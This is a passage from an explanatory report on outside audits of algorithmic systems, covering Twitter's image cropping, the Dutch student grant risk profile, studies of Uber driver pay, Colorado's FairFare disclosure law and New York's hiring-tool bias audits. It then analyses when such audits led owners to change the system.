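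The users' complaints clearly prompted the review. But Twitter could also give in easily, since hardly anybody wanted the automatic crop and nobody lost anything when it was removed. Boston had no such easy option with its school timetable. In November 2022, Elon Musk's new management cut the team behind Twitter's test. The photographs stayed uncropped, but Twitter lost the people most likely to find the next problem.

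### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. From 2012, DUO, the agency that pays the grant, used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, took a vocational course or lived close to their parents. Inspectors might then visit the address and question the neighbours. Students whom DUO judged to be cheating had to repay money and could be fined.

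In June 2023, three Dutch news organisations reported that, according to lawyers who defended such students, nearly all their clients had a migration background. Each student's file contained an ordinary reason for suspicion, such as an address near the family home, and the pattern appeared only when somebody compared the cases. The education minister suspended the profile soon afterwards.

Two audits followed. The ministry hired the accounting firm PwC, and DUO asked Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to examine the profile. DUO held no data on students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals covering more than 300,000 students. The auditors could then compare groups without learning any individual's background. They found that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often. The profile did not include origin, but these students were more likely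 to take vocational courses and live near their parents.

The minister apologised in March 2024. That November, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. This is the only case here in which the owner both dropped the rule and compensated the people it had already affected. The journalists and lawyers deserve much of the credit, since the profile was out of use before either audit began. The audits showed that a problem suspected from the cases of some lawyers' clients affected the whole system, and without that finding it would have been hard to justify repaying everyone. The national benefits scandal had also given ministers strong reason to take the problem seriously.

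### What Uber drivers learned from their own data

Uber's drivers in the UK used to know that the company kept 25% of each fare. In February 2023, it began introducing "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, investigated the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers. The non-profit used drivers' legal right to a copy of their personal data to obtain records for 258 of them, covering 1.5 million trips. A typical reply contained more than 40 files. The company decided how to present the records, which made the legal right less useful. The files didn't link payments to trips, so the researchers had to match them by time. The passenger's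 fare was also missing for the year before dynamic pricing began.

Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, and their choices affected how large a loss in pay the audit found. Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a trip, but an employment tribunal had also counted the time spent waiting for one. After inflation, average hourly pay fell 3% by Uber's definition, from £37.01 to £35.91, and 14% by the tribunal's, from £22.20 to £19.06.

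Uber had said its cut remained stable, and the average across trips was still 25%. But the median had risen to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of expensive fares than of cheap ones. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

The researchers also followed 114 drivers who had worked both before and after the change. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict from past trips. A model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on trips from 2022 did worse for 2023 than guessing the average.

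Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused all of this. Demand and the number of drivers competing for trips also changed during the same period. The drivers had volunteered, and those with complaints may have been more eager to do so.

Uber began showing UK drivers its average weekly cut around the end of 2024, some months before the study came out, but still didn't show its cut of each trip. Worker Info Exchange used the findings to press city governments for better public data. In November 2025 it sent Uber a legal demand to stop setting pay by algorithm, as a first step towards a collective claim in the Netherlands. The audit gave the drivers' side better evidence for campaigning and a possible lawsuit, but Binns and colleagues report no resulting rise in pay, new law or agreement with Uber.

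### FairFare and a disclosure law in Colorado

In 2023, a Colorado union that represents taxi-app drivers failed to get a bill passed that would have made the apps more transparent. Some organisers thought the companies' lobbyists had seemed more authoritative because they could cite internal data. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with the union to collect its own data.

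The researchers first suggested a sign in each car asking passengers to enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because a complaint from a passenger could get them removed from the app. The team instead used a payroll service that copies a driver's records, including the price the passenger paid, once the driver agrees and logs in. Forty-five drivers recruited by the union shared records of 76,625 trips. Uber kept about 30% of the price on average, but 80% or more on some trips.

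The union got a version of the law it wanted in June 2024. Since February 2025, the companies have had to show both driver and passenger, on a single screen after each trip, how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Drivers can now work out the company's share of each fare, but the law doesn't limit that share or set minimum pay.

Two union officials told the researchers that the data had helped them negotiate and had influenced the bill's wording. Calacci and colleagues caution that they can't trace any phrase in the law to their data, that one of them works part-time for the union, and that the officials may have been reluctant to criticise because they wanted the partnership to continue. Binns and colleagues later wrote simply that FairFare influenced the law, which on its own makes the evidence seem stronger than it is.

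The averages were also awkward for the campaign. Drivers had guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but the actual figure for those surveyed was 33%. Organisers found the extreme trips more useful. They were entitled to choose the evidence that suited them, as Uber's lobbyists presumably did, but a legislator would have needed the average too.

### New York's bias audits for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an audit before using certain automated tools to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer has to publish a summary on its website. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

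impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from 18. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits found by November 2024 after hundreds of hours of searching, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider usually can't tell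 a company that is ignoring the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

The published ratios are weak evidence of fairness. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of those they collected were above 0.8, but an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt. Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 30 applicants didn't give their sex, and the tool advanced three of them. If all 30 were women, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below 0.8 once they accounted for missing data.

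For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But an employer may interview only the top 5%. If men and women were equally likely to score above the median, the audit would report a perfect ratio of 1, even if nearly everyone in the top 5% were a man.

The city's enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

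It is hard to find a documented example of an employer changing or dropping a tool because of one of these audits. Some may have done so without it appearing in the public record. The city keeps no central collection of audits, not even a bare list like Canada's register, and employers often replace the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save copies themselves. If a city requires audits of planning software, keeping the old results would cost almost nothing and would let residents see whether a tool that missed kerbs one year still missed them the next.

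### Why the successes are easier to find

Researchers and journalists have more reason to write about an audit that changed something than one that a company ignored, so published cases can make audits look much more successful than they are. Suppose outsiders run 100 audits and ten lead to a change. If eight of those ten and nine of the other 90 become published case studies, a reader will find 17 cases and conclude that nearly half of all audits succeed, when only a tenth did. Nobody knows the actual numbers, though *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes successful audits by outsiders as relatively few.

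*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. A developer might fix dozens of faults before launch, or file the report and change nothing, and outsiders would not know which. Twitter did not publish the test it ran before launch, so its users could not tell whether the test had been careful.

Other studies end with the findings because nobody arranged for a system owner to respond. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer participants looked for harms in four kinds of system, including mental health chatbots and content moderation. The participants worked from written scenarios and had 30 minutes for the analysis. They traced many of the harms to early decisions, such as who defined "sexually explicit" for a moderation tool and whose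 norms that definition followed.

The participants worked in AI-related fields, but the scenarios described types of system rather than real products, so no company had anything specific to fix. The organisers state that they did not compare the workshop with an ordinary technical audit. The workshop therefore can't show that affected people find problems that experts miss, although they may well do so. Researchers could test this by giving affected people and experts the same working product, and having a third group judge the combined list of faults without knowing who found each one.

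People affected by a system can also miss problems in it. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, had 21 people in Glasgow examine two versions of a search engine. One mostly matched keywords, while the other was better at matching the meaning of a query and gave more convincing results. The researchers had secretly manipulated one set of rankings. Participants came to trust the more capable version, looked at it less critically and failed to notice the manipulation. Residents who review polished pictures of a new square could easily make the same mistake, so it would be sensible to plant a few known errors among the pictures and see how many they catch.

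All this assumes that an audit succeeds when the owner changes the system. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 22 public school teachers in Hawai‘i what kind of auditing tool they would want for AI in the classroom. State policy requires their schools to teach Hawaiian culture, which chatbots often get wrong. One chatbot gave a flattering account of Captain Cook that left out the diseases his crew brought and his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief.

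The teachers seldom talked about making the companies improve their products. They mostly wanted help with their own decisions, such as whether a lesson plan suited a class or whether to use AI for it at all. They also wanted to know who had written a source and who that person had learned from. The workshops produced designs for tools, not audits, so they can't show whether such help would work. But they suggest that an audit could succeed without changing the product, for example if it led a teacher to reject a bad lesson plan or a council to stop using an image generator for consultations. A study that looked only for new versions of the software would miss these results.

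### Conditions that recur where something changed

The main cases differ in what the auditors could get hold of and who stood behind them.

| Case | Access | Publicity | Legal power | Organised group | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Same as any developer | International press | None used | Researchers, later campaigners | Named companies cut their error rates |
| Twitter cropping | Anyone could post a test | Widely shared posts | None used | None | Ordinary photographs shown in full on phones |
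| Dutch student grants | Lawyers' cases, then agency data and national statistics | National press | Minister controlled the agency | Journalists and lawyers | Profile dropped, students repaid |
| FairFare | Drivers' own records | Some, through campaigners | State legislature | Union | Disclosure law |
| UK Uber study | Records obtained by legal request | Some, through campaigners | Right to personal data | Non-profit for gig workers | No reported change in pay |
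| New York hiring | Employers' summaries | Press coverage of the law | City department, weakly enforced | None built into the law | No documented change to a tool |

In the cases where something changed, the auditors had data or access that the owner could not easily withhold, and the findings reached people whose opinion mattered to the owner. The changes that went beyond the software itself came in the Dutch and Colorado cases, which involved an organised group or a public body with legal power. An owner can also stop a system mainly because of its own tests, as Amsterdam did when it ended Smart Check after its own pilot.

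This pattern comes from a handful of well-known cases, which can't establish what causes change. The conditions also tend to occur together. A union can recruit drivers, which brings in data, which interests journalists, and one union's case can't show which of these mattered most. The UK Uber study met all four conditions to some degree, but pay didn't rise. One likely reason, which the table omits, is what the owner would lose by making the change. Twitter gave up a feature that few people liked, while Uber's revenue after paying the driver had risen by £3.23 for each hour on a trip, an increase it had an obvious reason to keep.

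Auditors need reliable data as well as access to it. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. They found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as handing over fewer records or altering them, could make an auditor's estimates unreliable. The problem is worst for small groups. If an auditor has records for 50 wheelchair users and the system was wrong about ten of them, the estimated error rate is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 records, the margin would be about 2.5 points. Totals can be enough to answer a simple question, as they were in the Dutch case. But an owner who offers only a small sample can appear cooperative while making it very hard to prove anything.

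Street designs are easier for outsiders to audit because much of the evidence is in public view. A disability group in the Montréal borough could measure 200 kerbs without asking anyone and compare them with the published list of streets. It would still need the borough's scores to show that the model was at fault, and a council member willing to reopen the list.

Researchers could better test whether publicity leads to fixes by choosing at random whom to name first. They might audit the planning software of 40 councils, send each council its own results, name 20 chosen at random, and retest all 40 six months later before naming the rest. If the named councils had fixed many more faults, publicity would be the likely reason. Because the delay would leave some residents uninformed for half a year, the researchers would have to publish any dangerous fault immediately, such as a tool directing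 wheelchair users onto a road without a pavement.
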